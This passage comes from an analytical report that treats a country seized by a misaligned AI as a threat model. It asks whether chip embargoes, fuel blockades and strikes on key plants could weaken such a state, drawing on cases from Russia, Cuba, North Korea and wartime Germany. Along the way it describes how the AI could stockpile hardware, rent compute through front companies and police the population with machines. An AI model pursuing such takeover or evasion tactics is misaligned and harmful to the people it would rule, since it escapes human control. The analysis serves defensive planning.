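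Smuggled chips have been quite affordable for buyers. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators sold there for as much as $490,000, about 50 per cent above the American price. Buying 113 servers a year at that price would cost the hypothetical state about $55 million. A government with oil to sell could afford even five times as much, though a very poor one might struggle.

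Smugglers usually buy through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then send the goods on. In December 2025 American prosecutors alleged that a group had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of accelerators, and that its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Buyers can also rent hardware abroad over the internet. 정 reports that the United States extended its controls in November 2026 to Chinese companies that use American chips in foreign data centres. A captured state could rent chips this way through a front company unless outsiders also cut its network links.

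These figures probably overstate what a captured state could get. China has a vast electronics industry, thousands of possible importers and busy ports, so smugglers can hide a crate of servers among many legal ones. A closed autocracy with two border crossings and little trade would be easier to watch. Middlemen might also refuse to help if they believed the buyer was a hostile AI, although some would want the money and others would not know who was buying.

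### Russia's chips and aircraft

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, home to almost every leading chipmaker, all restricted chip sales to it. Russia's semiconductor imports still rose from about $1.8 billion in 2021 to about $2.5 billion in 2022, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold the chips to Russia, and investigators kept finding recently made American parts in Russian missiles.

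Russia's higher spending did not necessarily buy more chips. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the average price of restricted goods sent from China to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the price of the same kinds of goods sent from China to other countries rose by only 9 per cent. If Russian buyers had paid 87 per cent more for every chip, $2.5 billion would have bought a quarter fewer chips than $1.8 billion did before the war.

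Many of the chips in missiles are ordinary parts that manufacturers sell by the million for washing machines and cars, so nobody could trace them all. Officials could much more easily record who owns accelerators, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a few companies. Russia's experience is therefore a better guide to the supply of cheap parts for patrol robots, power supplies and cameras than to the supply of accelerators. Judging by the records of large computing centres, a captured state may also run out of those cheap parts first.

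Russian airlines faced a ban much closer to a full cut-off. In 2022 Boeing and Airbus stopped sending them spare parts, technical manuals and advice. The airlines kept more than 400 Western jets leased from foreign owners. Aeroflot, the national airline, soon began taking parts from some of its aircraft, including a nearly new Airbus A350, to keep others flying. The government planned to have about two-thirds of the foreign fleet still in service at the end of 2025.

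Other parts came from abroad. Reuters found in Russian customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached the country's airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries such as the Emirates, Turkey, China and Kyrgyzstan. Passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but returned to the 2021 level by 2024.

This made the airlines less reliable. *Novaya Gazeta Europe*, an exiled Russian newspaper, counted about 200 aviation incidents in the first eleven months of 2024, compared with about 160 in all of 2023. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus with a hydraulic failure landed in a wheat field, and everybody on board survived. No Russian airline lost a passenger in the crash of a Boeing or Airbus during the first three years of the ban. Incident counts are a crude measure because they depend on what the press hears about. Maintenance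 that mechanics skip today may also cause an accident many years later.

The ban did not ground the fleet quickly, contrary to some predictions, because Russia had many aircraft to strip for parts, experienced mechanics and neighbours who were happy to trade. A captured state would be in a similar position if it had bought far more servers and robots than it needed. The AI might also tolerate breakdowns that an airline would not, because a patrol robot can fail without killing many people.

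Restrictions on chips and spare parts might be stricter for a captured state than they have been for Russia, because China, India and Turkey, which had no reason to fear Russian airlines, might fear a hostile AI. But they would need to stop resale as well as their own exports, and officials inspecting aircraft parts in Kyrgyzstan would have to care as much about enforcement as officials in Washington.

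### What a cut-off costs the countries that impose it

Outsiders also lose money, and sometimes supplies, when they cut off a country, and with China the losses would be enormous. American chipmakers get more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has some 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Rare earths are metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to refine.

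China has already used this advantage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within weeks Ford had to close a car plant in Chicago for several days. Beijing announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year under a truce with the United States. In return, because it needed Chinese metals, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export bans to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

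The companies that supply China would lose as well. Faisal expects China to provide about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2026. IO+ estimates that servicing machines in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and that up to $9 billion in total sales to China could be at risk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable", and his government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to block it. China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so a company could be unable to obey both governments.

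CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's servicing would also raise computer and server prices everywhere, because it would reduce the output of China's two big memory makers when memory is already scarce. Faisal reports that some observers therefore expect Washington to keep granting servicing licences even if the bill passes.

These disputes are about ordinary rivalry between governments. If an AI openly took over China, other countries would have far more reason to accept the losses. But China could cut off their rare earths and memory chips on the same day, and their factories might run short before China's scanners wore out. A small captured autocracy could seldom make a comparable threat. The case for cutting off a captured state is therefore strongest for the states that could do the least harm.

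### Whether embargoes teach a country to do without

ASML argues that the MATCH Act would backfire because a forced blockade would speed up the development of Chinese chipmaking equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Critics of the bill cited by IO+ similarly warn that Chinese chipmakers who could no longer get their scanners serviced might take them apart and copy them. James argues in *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* that each ban gives Chinese firms another reason to buy at home, and that each Chinese machine that works makes the next ban less effective.

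ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but it could still be right. A Chinese fab has little reason to risk its production on a local machine when better foreign ones are freely available. Once it can't get those, it has to buy from the local supplier, which then gains money and practice. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on research that reached a similar conclusion.

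The usual reply is that China was going to try to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking tools regardless. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that these plans began long before the United States expanded its controls. Chinese officials had named lithography as a strategic technology years earlier, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out, yet it remains the weakest part of their chip industry. On this view, foreign sales gave China's fabs the machines they needed while its own toolmakers caught up, and did not keep the country dependent.

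China's progress also came partly from gaps in the controls. Fuller (2023) blamed loose American licensing for SMIC's success with an advanced phone processor, and found that China had made little headway in replacing the most important foreign equipment. The rush to buy scanners before the Dutch rules tightened fits this explanation. Governments that introduce restrictions slowly give the target time to stock up, and a captured state could stock up during a long public debate about whether an AI was in charge.

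Both sides could be partly right, since an embargo can slow a country down for ten years and still leave it more independent at the end. But the argument for continuing to sell is weaker for a captured state. A human government may be content to rely on imports while they are cheap and reliable. A misaligned AI that wanted to stay in power would have a strong reason to start ending that reliance on its first day, whether or not anyone had threatened it. Selling it scanners in the hope of keeping it dependent would mostly help it become independent sooner.

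## What autocracies do when fuel and power run short

Shortages of fuel and electricity usually impoverish the people of a closed state without removing its rulers. Cuba's government was still in office in December 2026 after almost a year of an American fuel blockade, and North Korea's survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. When shortages do bring down an autocrat, soldiers or police have usually changed sides first. An AI with automated police would be much less vulnerable to such defections, although its machines would need electricity that human police can do without.

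### Cuba's grid before the blockade

Cuba makes most of its electricity by burning oil. Some of its power stations have run for more than 40 years, according to Xinhua's *Cuba denounces U.S. fuel blockade on power generation* (2026). The island pumps some heavy crude. Venezuela was long its main foreign supplier, and Mexico also sold it oil.

Cuba's grid was failing well before the United States cut off the fuel. On 18 October 2024 the largest power station, Antonio Guiteras, broke down and the whole island lost electricity. Restoring full service took about six days. More national blackouts followed in November and December 2024 and in March and September 2025. Old plants, missing spare parts and shrinking Venezuelan deliveries all contributed, so the blockade can't be the only cause of the problems in 2026.

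A national blackout can start with one fault. Power stations have to generate as much power as customers use at every moment. If a station or a major line fails and the other stations have no spare capacity, the frequency of the current drops, and the remaining stations disconnect to avoid damage. Engineers then restart a few small stations and reconnect the country in stages.

### The fuel cut-off and the collapses

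In December 2025 the United States began seizing tankers that carried Venezuelan oil. On 3 January 2026 American forces removed the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Venezuelan oil shipments to Cuba stopped. Mexico had suspended its own shipments by 27 January. On 29 January President Trump signed an order authorising tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has denied that Washington blocks oil shipments, and Cuba's foreign minister cited the order in reply.

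On 5 February, Cuban President Miguel Díaz-Canel announced that no fuel had arrived from abroad since December. He revived the "zero option", a 1990s plan for living without any oil. The plan involved extreme rationing, draught animals and cooking with charcoal, according to La Prensa Latina's *Díaz-Canel confirma que Cuba no ha recibido combustible desde diciembre* (2026). Xinhua's *Cuba rejects Rubio's claim that U.S. does not block oil shipments* (2026) reports that Cuba normally needs about eight fuel shipments a month, but by early June it had received only one cargo of crude all year, about 100,000 tonnes from a Russian tanker.

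Smaller amounts of fuel probably got through. From late February the United States let companies resell Venezuelan oil to Cuban private businesses. CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* reports that by October American officials had stopped 90 small shipments of biodiesel, worth about $33,000 each on average. Nobody has published how many others arrived.

Cuba's whole grid collapsed on 16 and 21 March 2026. The next collapse, on 6 July, was the third of the year, according to CNA's *Cuba slowly gets power back after third nationwide blackout in six months* (2026). After another collapse on 10 July, the utility needed more than 24 hours to restart the system, according to Jamaica Observer's *Cuba restores its electrical grid after blackout* (2026). By 14 July, the grid had collapsed for the third time that month. It failed again on 2 August, for the sixth time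 by Ortiz's count in *Cuba Faces Challenge in Restoring Power After Sixth Nationwide Blackout* (2026).

Sources disagree on how many collapses came before the one on 18 September. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* calls it at least the sixth since January. Morales (2026), in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026*, counts it as the eighth, which would put a seventh between 2 August and 18 September. On 25 October a fault on one line cut off the eastern provinces of Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo, while the rest of the grid stayed up.

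Most Cubans also lost power on days when the grid did not collapse. The state electricity company publishes a daily forecast for the evening, when demand is highest. The figures below come from three reports of that forecast: Aguilar's *Cuba Faces Historic Power Outages as Electrical Deficit Exceeds 2,200 MW* (2026), Rojas's *Electricity Supply in Cuba to Cover Less Than 36% of Peak Demand* (2026), and *La UNE pronostica una afectación de 1625 MW en horario pico* (2026), from the state news site Cubadebate.

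| Evening in 2026 | Power available | Peak demand | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 1,065 MW | 3,200 MW | 33% |
| 26 October | 1,030 MW | 2,900 MW | 36% |
| 4 December | 1,255 MW | 2,850 MW | 44% |

*Forecasts by Cuba's state electricity company.*

Cuba's worst recorded power shortfall was 2,341 MW on 8 July, according to Diario de Cuba's *El sistema eléctrico en Cuba pende de un hilo* (2026). Much of the improvement since then reflects lower demand in the cooler months.

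### Who kept the lights on, and who kept power

Some areas of Cuba had no electricity for 20 to 22 hours a day. In September state television claimed that Havana no longer had blackouts caused by a lack of generation, but Dominguez (2026) points out in *Cuban Government Boasts About Electrical Improvements Despite Over 1,200 MW Remaining Idle* that the city's own figures contradicted this. Cuba's rulers very probably supplied barracks and police stations first, but the utility's daily bulletin doesn't list them separately, so the published figures can't confirm it.

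Ordinary Cubans suffered badly. The United Nations human rights office reported in June that infant mortality had risen to 9.9 per 1,000 births, food production had fallen by 60 per cent, and medicines were available at 30 per cent of the normal level. In February only 44 of Havana's 106 rubbish trucks had fuel.

The United States reportedly wanted a new government in Havana by the end of the year, but it got concessions instead. Cuba opened talks, released more than 2,000 prisoners in April, passed free-market reforms and authorised its first foreign-backed venture to import fuel. But Díaz-Canel refused any negotiation that depended on changing the political system, and by 30 June the talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill* (2026). The United States later offered fuel if Cuba privatised its energy sector. The Cuban government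 formally rejected the offer, according to *Trump Proposes Fuel Aid to Cuba with a Major Condition* (Jimenez, 2026).

Cubans have protested against the blackouts since February, but the security forces have stayed loyal. In early December Díaz-Canel was still president and head of the Communist Party, and he received a delegation of Colombian legislators (official account in Cubadebate, *Recibió Díaz-Canel delegación de congresistas colombianos*, 2026). The National Assembly was due to meet on 17 December.

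The country has also found some substitutes for fuel. Around midday on 3 December, solar parks supplied up to 687 MW, more than half of the total supply the utility expected for the next evening. The same day, Díaz-Canel attended the opening of a large battery storage site in the eastern province of Holguín. Panels and batteries keep working after a blockade begins, so a state that buys them beforehand needs less fuel during one.

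After eleven months, even a fuel cut-off that left more than half of peak electricity demand unmet had not turned the police or the army against the Cuban government, though that is a short test and the government could still fall. The blockade was also easier to enforce than one against most countries would be, because Cuba is an island and American troops had just removed the president of its main supplier.

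### North Korea after the Soviet Union

North Korea has been through a longer shortage. The Soviet Union had sold it oil and machinery on easy terms, but in 1991 began to demand hard currency, which North Korea did not have. Moscow was trying to save money, not topple the North Korean government, so this was not strictly a cut-off, but it still caused a shortage.

North Korea published almost no statistics, so outsiders had to estimate the damage. Crude oil imports fell from about 2.5 million tonnes in 1990 to 0.3 million in 1999, according to South Korean figures. Electricity generation fell from about 27.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 1990 to 17 billion in 1998. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by roughly 30 per cent in all.

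In North Korea, each shortage made the others worse. Coal mines needed electricity to pump out water, power stations needed coal, and the railways that carried the coal ran mostly on electricity. Fertiliser factories needed electricity, coal and rail transport. Harvests fell even before the floods of 1995 and 1996, and the state could no longer feed the cities through its ration system.

Estimates of the death toll range from about 240,000 to 3.5 million, in a population of some 22 million. The highest figures extrapolate from interviews with refugees in China, many of whom came from the hardest-hit provinces. Demographers using the 1993 and 2008 censuses get much lower figures. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), put the toll at 600,000 to one million.

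The government survived all this and a succession. Kim Il Sung, who had ruled since the country was founded, died in July 1994, and his son Kim Jong Il took over without an uprising. The new leader gave the army first claim on resources and let much of the north-east go without rations. Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), attribute the regime's endurance partly to the privileges it gives its elite and to security agencies that watch each other. The regime apparently had one serious scare, in 1995, when, according to defectors, officers of the Sixth Corps in the starving north-east plotted against it. It disbanded the corps.

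Outsiders also helped North Korea. China kept sending some oil, and foreign governments and the United Nations sent food from 1995. The United States, the regime's chief enemy, led a consortium that became one of its main fuel suppliers. Under a deal signed in 1994, the consortium delivered up to 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. An AI hiding behind a human ruler could seek a similar deal.

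Cuba's government also survived the loss of Soviet trade, which had provided at least 70 per cent of the country's imports. But other Soviet clients fell, so these two survivors are a misleading sample. In Afghanistan, President Najibullah stayed in power for almost three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989. Soviet aid ended at the start of 1992. His air force ran short of fuel, he could no longer pay his militias, and one of their commanders, Abdul Rashid Dostum, joined the rebels. The government fell in April. Losing a patron's fuel and money can therefore destroy a regime quickly if its armed supporters are free to leave and an enemy is ready to take them in.

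### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known dataset on economic sanctions, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, covers episodes since the First World War. The 2007 edition of their book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, written with Barbara Oegg, counts 70 of 204 episodes (34 per cent) as successes. Of the 80 episodes aimed at regime change or democracy, 25 (31 per cent) succeeded.

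The book counts an episode as a success if the product of two scores is nine or more. Each score runs from one to four. The first rates how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and the second rates how much the sanctions contributed. A goal achieved in part with substantial help from sanctions therefore counts as a success (3 × 3 = 9), while a goal achieved in full for other reasons does not (4 × 2 = 8).

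The political scientist Robert Pape thought this far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, the concession followed sanctions or the threat of them, and nothing else explained it better. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 cases, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were not really economic sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. That left five successes out of 115, or about 4 per cent.

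Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force, whereas the dataset was meant to show whether they help. Pape's figure is more relevant if outsiders hope that a cut-off alone will end the AI's rule. If they would also send troops or support a mutiny, the dataset's higher figure is a better guide to whether the cut-off is worth imposing. Both counts may understate the power of sanctions, because governments that expect to suffer badly sometimes give in before anyone imposes them.

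Autocracies seem to withstand sanctions better than democracies. *The Domestic Political Costs of Economic Sanctions* (Allen 2008) finds that sanctions tend to provoke protest against the government in open political systems, but much less in closed ones. *Dealing with Tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright 2010) finds that dictators who rule through personal patronage are more likely than other autocrats to lose power under sanctions, because they need foreign income to pay their supporters. Single-party and military regimes raise more tax at home and spend it on repression and on keeping allies happy.

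A state that an AI captured through a single isolated ruler would look like one of these fragile personal dictatorships. But an AI that no longer needed human supporters would not have to pay for their loyalty, so the weakness that Escribà-Folch and Wright identify would mostly disappear. The weakness would remain while the AI was still hiding, because the old elite would notice if the money stopped.

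All these studies also treat sanctions as a way of bargaining with people. A human government can give up a weapons programme and stay in office, or its leaders can retire abroad. A misaligned AI might make any concession except giving up control. The studies are therefore much more useful for judging whether economic hardship would split a regime than whether the AI would yield.

### Human and machine police in a blackout

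Human police need very little electricity or fuel, because officers can recognise faces without cameras and travel on foot. During the national blackout of October 2024, the Cuban government cut internet access and sent police into the streets of Havana to clear protesters by force. North Korea organises households into neighbourhood units of about 20 to 40 families, each with a leader who reports on the others, and this system can run without electricity.

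Automated police lose some of these abilities as soon as the power fails. AI accelerators have to shut down within minutes if their cooling stops, cameras can't send pictures if the network is down, and patrol robots stop when their batteries run out. This difference makes the autocracy easier to win back, but how much easier depends on which part of the system loses power.

The data centre is the easiest part to protect. An accelerator, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so the hypothetical state's 10,000 would need about 15 MW. That is just over 1 per cent of what Cuba expected to have available on the evening of 4 December. Cuba's solar parks produced 4,418 megawatt-hours the day before, about twelve times what the centre would use in a day, though the centre would need batteries to run on solar power at night. Running on its own diesel generators, it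 would burn some 30,000 tonnes of fuel a year. A tanker carrying as much diesel as the Russian ship carried crude could supply it for three years, if the fuel kept that long and somebody serviced the engines.

Generators are no help without a stockpile of fuel. Dominguez reports that Cuba had more than 1,200 MW of generating capacity idle in September because it had no fuel. After 2005, the island had spread hundreds of small generators around the country so that one breakdown could not black out the whole country, but most of them needed the same imported diesel and fuel oil.

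Cameras and phone masts are harder to keep running. The state's million cameras would need only 10 MW if each used 10 watts, but most would share circuits with people's homes, and a utility usually switches off a whole circuit at a time. To keep watching a district, the AI would have to supply the whole district with power or give every camera and mast its own solar panel and battery. It could do this around the capital, though perhaps not in every village. In a shortage like Cuba's, large parts of the country would go unwatched for most of the day. People there could meet and plan, but their phones wouldn't work either, so coordinating with other towns would be slow.

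Shortages give soldiers and police reasons to defect. Najibullah's militias left when he stopped paying them, and the officers of the Sixth Corps were stationed among starving people. An AI's patrol machines would have no hungry relatives. They also wouldn't need the extra rations and flats that autocrats use to keep policemen loyal, so the AI could keep control with a much smaller share of what the country produced. This counts heavily against winning the country back, because shortages have brought governments down mainly by causing defections, and seldom through blackouts alone.

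People would still have to run the power system. The AI could keep a few thousand engineers well fed even in a famine, and threaten their families. The engineers' best chance to resist would come after the national grid collapsed, when crews at power stations and substations across the country would have to reconnect it in the right order. Reconnecting Cuba's grid took more than a day in July, with everyone presumably trying to hurry. If the crews in a captured state worked slowly or made deliberate mistakes, the AI's generators would keep its data centre running, but it would have few working cameras to show who was responsible.

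## Whether the loss of a few vital plants stops an economy

Economies usually survive the loss of a few vital plants, because people ration what is left and find other ways to produce what they need. They break down when an attacker removes almost all of something that has no substitute, and keeps removing it as fast as people rebuild. A closed state cut off from trade has fewer substitutes than an open economy, since it can't buy the missing goods elsewhere. But an AI that cared little about the population's comfort could take more from civilians than a human government would dare to.

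### The industrial web

In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, taught that a modern economy was like a web that would fail if bombers destroyed a few of its nodes. *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West 1999) reconstructs the theory from lecture notes, because nobody at the school wrote it down in one document. In 1939 Major Muir Fairchild told his students that the whole economic structure depended on each of its elements continuing to work. According to the theory, destroying the right few plants would stop other factories for lack of power and parts, and the suffering population would lose the will to fight.

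According to *Vital and Vulnerable*, a chapter on two of Fairchild's lectures, he thought this both more ethical and more effective than bombing civilians directly. He thought economists and statisticians should choose the targets. In August 1941 several former instructors wrote the theory into an American war plan, which named electric power, transport and oil as the main targets in Germany.

Industrial countries also adapted to blockades in the First World War and fought for four years. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) describes how the banker Ivan Bloch had argued in 1899 that these countries depended so much on trade that a modern war would quickly starve them.

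According to the industrial web theory, a whole country can have single points of failure. The Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War tested this theory and killed at least 305,000 people there. Wartime Germany resembles a captured state in some ways, because it was a police state under blockade whose leader would not give up power. But it was also one of the world's largest industrial economies and could plunder much of Europe, which few closed autocracies could do.

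### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

Most machines with turning parts need bearings, and about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the plants and 36 were lost. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff examined German factories and records as the war ended, found that Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

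The German government gave one official priority for workers and materials to restore production. Companies spread the work over more sites, engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and factories used up their large stocks. The bombs had also damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. By the autumn of 1944 output had returned to its earlier level despite further raids, and the Survey found no sign that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

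The attack on synthetic fuel, which began in May 1944, had a very different result. Germany had little natural oil, so it made fuel from coal, and these plants were its only source of aviation fuel. Their output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. As many as 350,000 people worked to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. The largest, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, but the bombers returned 21 times, and it averaged only 9 per cent of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The Allies dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on Leuna, about 50 per cent more than they dropped in the whole campaign against ball bearings.

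Within months the fuel shortage reached the front. The air force cut its pilot training, and early in 1945 Soviet troops overran German tanks that had run out of petrol. The fuel plants had also supplied much of the nitrogen for explosives and the gases for making rubber, so output of both fell too. This was closer to what Fairchild had predicted.

| Product | Before | After the attacks | What followed |
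|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings at Schweinfurt | 100% | 35% (September 1943) | Old level by autumn 1944 |
| Messerschmitt 109 fighters a month | 725 (July 1943) | 357 (December 1943) | Output of all fighters peaked in September 1944 |
| Synthetic fuel, tons a month | 316,000 | 17,000 (September 1944) | Small recovery |
| Aviation fuel from the same plants, tons a month | 175,000 (April 1944) | 5,000 (September 1944) | Small recovery |
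| Railway wagons loaded a week | 900,000 (August 1944) | 214,000 (early March 1945) | Collapse |

*Figures from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey.*

The Allies never prioritized electric power, the first target named in the 1941 plan, partly because they believed Germany could switch power from one region to another. The Survey's staff concluded that this was wrong. They calculated that destroying 45 large power stations would have cut Germany's generating capacity by almost 40 per cent, and the stations would have been slow to repair.

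Attacks on the railways and canals did the most damage to the economy as a whole. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, note that arms production fell one or two months after rail shipments did. Factories could switch to another kind of bearing, but they had no other way to move coal in bulk. Even so, this hardly supports the theory that hitting a few nodes would be enough, because in the final phase the Allies were dropping about 285,000 tons of bombs every three months and their armies were closing in from both sides.

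### Olson on substitution

The American economist Mançur Olson explained in 1962 that the loss of the bearings had done so little harm because German industry had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do. When supplies fell, those users switched to plain bearings, which left the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them. The American planners had assumed that products such as lorries each needed a fixed number of ball bearings and could not be built any other way. The economic historian Mark Harrison summarises Olson's argument in a column for VoxEU.

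Olson argued that only some uses of a good are essential, not the good itself. Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 food imports had fallen to about half their level at the start of the war, yet people were eating about as many calories as before. They ate more bread and potatoes and less sugar and fruit, and farmers ploughed up grassland to grow crops.

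He also thought that substitution had limits. A poor country has fewer luxuries to give up than a rich one, and enough of the scarce good has to remain for essential uses. If the plants outside Schweinfurt kept working normally, Germany still had about two-thirds of its usual supply of new bearings in September 1943. A year later, its synthetic fuel plants were making 5 per cent of their usual output, and that fuel was already a substitute for oil that Germany did not have.

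A poor captured state would have few luxuries to give up, but the AI would decide what counted as essential. Harrison and Voth call the German civilian economy a "shock absorber" for the war effort. They cite a British study of 35 towns in which the heavily bombed ones produced 13.7 per cent less in total than the others but only 6 per cent less war material. By 1944 the German government was reluctant to take more from civilians because it feared unrest. An AI with automated police might treat private heating, most travel and most schooling as inessential, and stop taking from civilians only when its engineers became too hungry to work well.

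Substitution also uses up materials and reduces output. Germany moved 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, and according to Harrison and Voth this took more than 70 per cent of its available building materials. German officials estimated that spreading out production lost them up to half of the Messerschmitt fighters they could otherwise have built between mid-1943 and early 1944. A captured state that scattered its workshops to protect them would likewise get less from each one.

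Harrison and Voth report newer research on German cities that the Allies bombed at least once. The chance that a resistance group would start operating in such a city was 7.6 per cent in a month without bombing and 17.6 per cent in a month with bombing. But foreign armies ended Hitler's regime. The most serious attempt to remove him from inside, in July 1944, came from army officers, and an automated state might have no such officers.

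### The arithmetic of a missing input

Economists often describe substitution with this formula:

Y = [a·x^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a)]^(s/(s−1))

Y is output as a share of its normal level, and x is the share of the scarce input that remains. The weight a is roughly the share of producers' costs that normally goes to that input. The supply of everything else stays the same. The term s measures how easily producers can substitute other inputs for the scarce one. If s is 0.5, for example, a 10 per cent rise in the input's relative price makes producers use about 5 per cent less of it, relative to everything else.

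Suppose an economy loses half of an input with a weight of 5 per cent, and s is 0.5. Then (s−1)/s is −1, and the sum in the brackets is 0.05 × 0.5^−1 + 0.95, or 1.05. The outer exponent is also −1, so output is 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent of normal. When s is 1, the outer exponent involves dividing by zero, so economists use the value the formula approaches, x^a, which here gives 97 per cent.

| Ease of substitution | 90% of the input left | 50% left | 10% left |
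|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 99.5% | 97% | 89% |
| s = 0.5 | 99.4% | 95% | 69% |
| s = 0.1 | 99.2% | 69% | 14% |
| No substitution | 90% | 50% | 10% |

*Output as a share of normal for an input with a weight of 5 per cent.*

A small loss does little harm unless substitution is completely impossible, but a very large loss can be ruinous even when substitution is fairly easy. If bearings and synthetic fuel each had a weight of 5 per cent and an s of 0.5, losing a third of the bearings would leave output at 98 per cent of normal, while losing 95 per cent of the fuel would leave it at about 51 per cent. The real weights and substitutes were different, but the size of the loss probably explains much of why the two campaigns ended so differently.

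The value of s is usually low at first and rises as people redesign products and build new plants. Stockpiles give them time to do this. A sudden and nearly complete cut-off would therefore do more damage to a captured state than restrictions that grew tighter over several years, even if both ended at the same level.

Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that a small change in one industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales, which suggests that the loss of a cheap input can't matter much. If an industry's sales equal 5 per cent of national income, a 10 per cent fall in its productivity costs the country about 0.5 per cent. By this rule, a power company is no more important than a supermarket chain with the same sales.

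David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi explained why the rule fails for large shocks in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). If an input is hard to replace, its price rises by a larger proportion than its quantity falls. Buyers then spend more of their income on it, and each further loss does more harm than the last. Crude oil was worth 1.8 per cent of world output in 1972 and 7.6 per cent in 1979. At the 1972 share, a 13 per cent loss of oil would reduce world output by about 0.23 per cent (0.13 × 1.8). At the average of the two shares, 4.7 per cent, it would reduce output by about 0.61 per cent, nearly three times as much.

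Baqaee and Farhi also found that the damage depends on whether workers and equipment can move to where the shortage is. An AI with complete authority could order people to move, but that would not teach them how to make transformers.

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas imports. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans argued about whether their economy could survive a sudden end to Russian gas. The chief executive of the chemicals company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the whole economy. In March 2022 Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists, including Baqaee, published *What If?*, which forecast a loss of 0.5 to 3 per cent of GDP. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models, and the economist Tom Krebs later put the possible loss as high as 12 per cent.

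The formula shows why the forecasts differed so much. If gas has a weight of 1 per cent and an economy loses 30 per cent of it, output falls by about 2.3 per cent when s is 0.1, but by 30 per cent with no substitution. Industry leaders were thinking of particular factories that could not run on anything else, while Bachmann and colleagues considered the whole economy, which could import some of those factories' products.

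Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline around the end of August. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reviewed the debate in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Moll and Schularick had worked on the original forecast, so they were partly judging their own work. They found that Germany used about a fifth less gas over the following autumn and winter, and industry about a quarter less. Chemical companies made less ammonia and imported it instead. Other firms switched to oil, households turned down their heating, and Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December.

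Output of the most energy-intensive goods fell by nearly a fifth, but the German economy did not collapse. GDP grew by more than 1 per cent in 2022 and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. These figures are only a rough test of the forecast, which compared Germany with and without the cut-off. Before the invasion, forecasters had expected growth of about 4 per cent in 2022, and the lost gas was one of several reasons growth fell short. Germany also had the summer to fill its gas stores, and the winter was mild. Still, the result was much closer to the economists' forecast than to the warnings of ruin.

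Many of Germany's best substitutes in 2022 came from abroad. A captured state could turn down its people's heating, but under a complete cut-off it could not import ammonia or liquefied gas. It would have to adapt as Germany did in 1943, using its own stocks, workshops and spare capacity. In an open economy under spread control, the same foreign suppliers that kept German industry running in 2022 would do the same for the AI's power stations and data centres.

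### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iran attacked data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. These are much closer to what a captured state would depend on. AWS divides its data centres into regions and each region into several separate zones, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others working.

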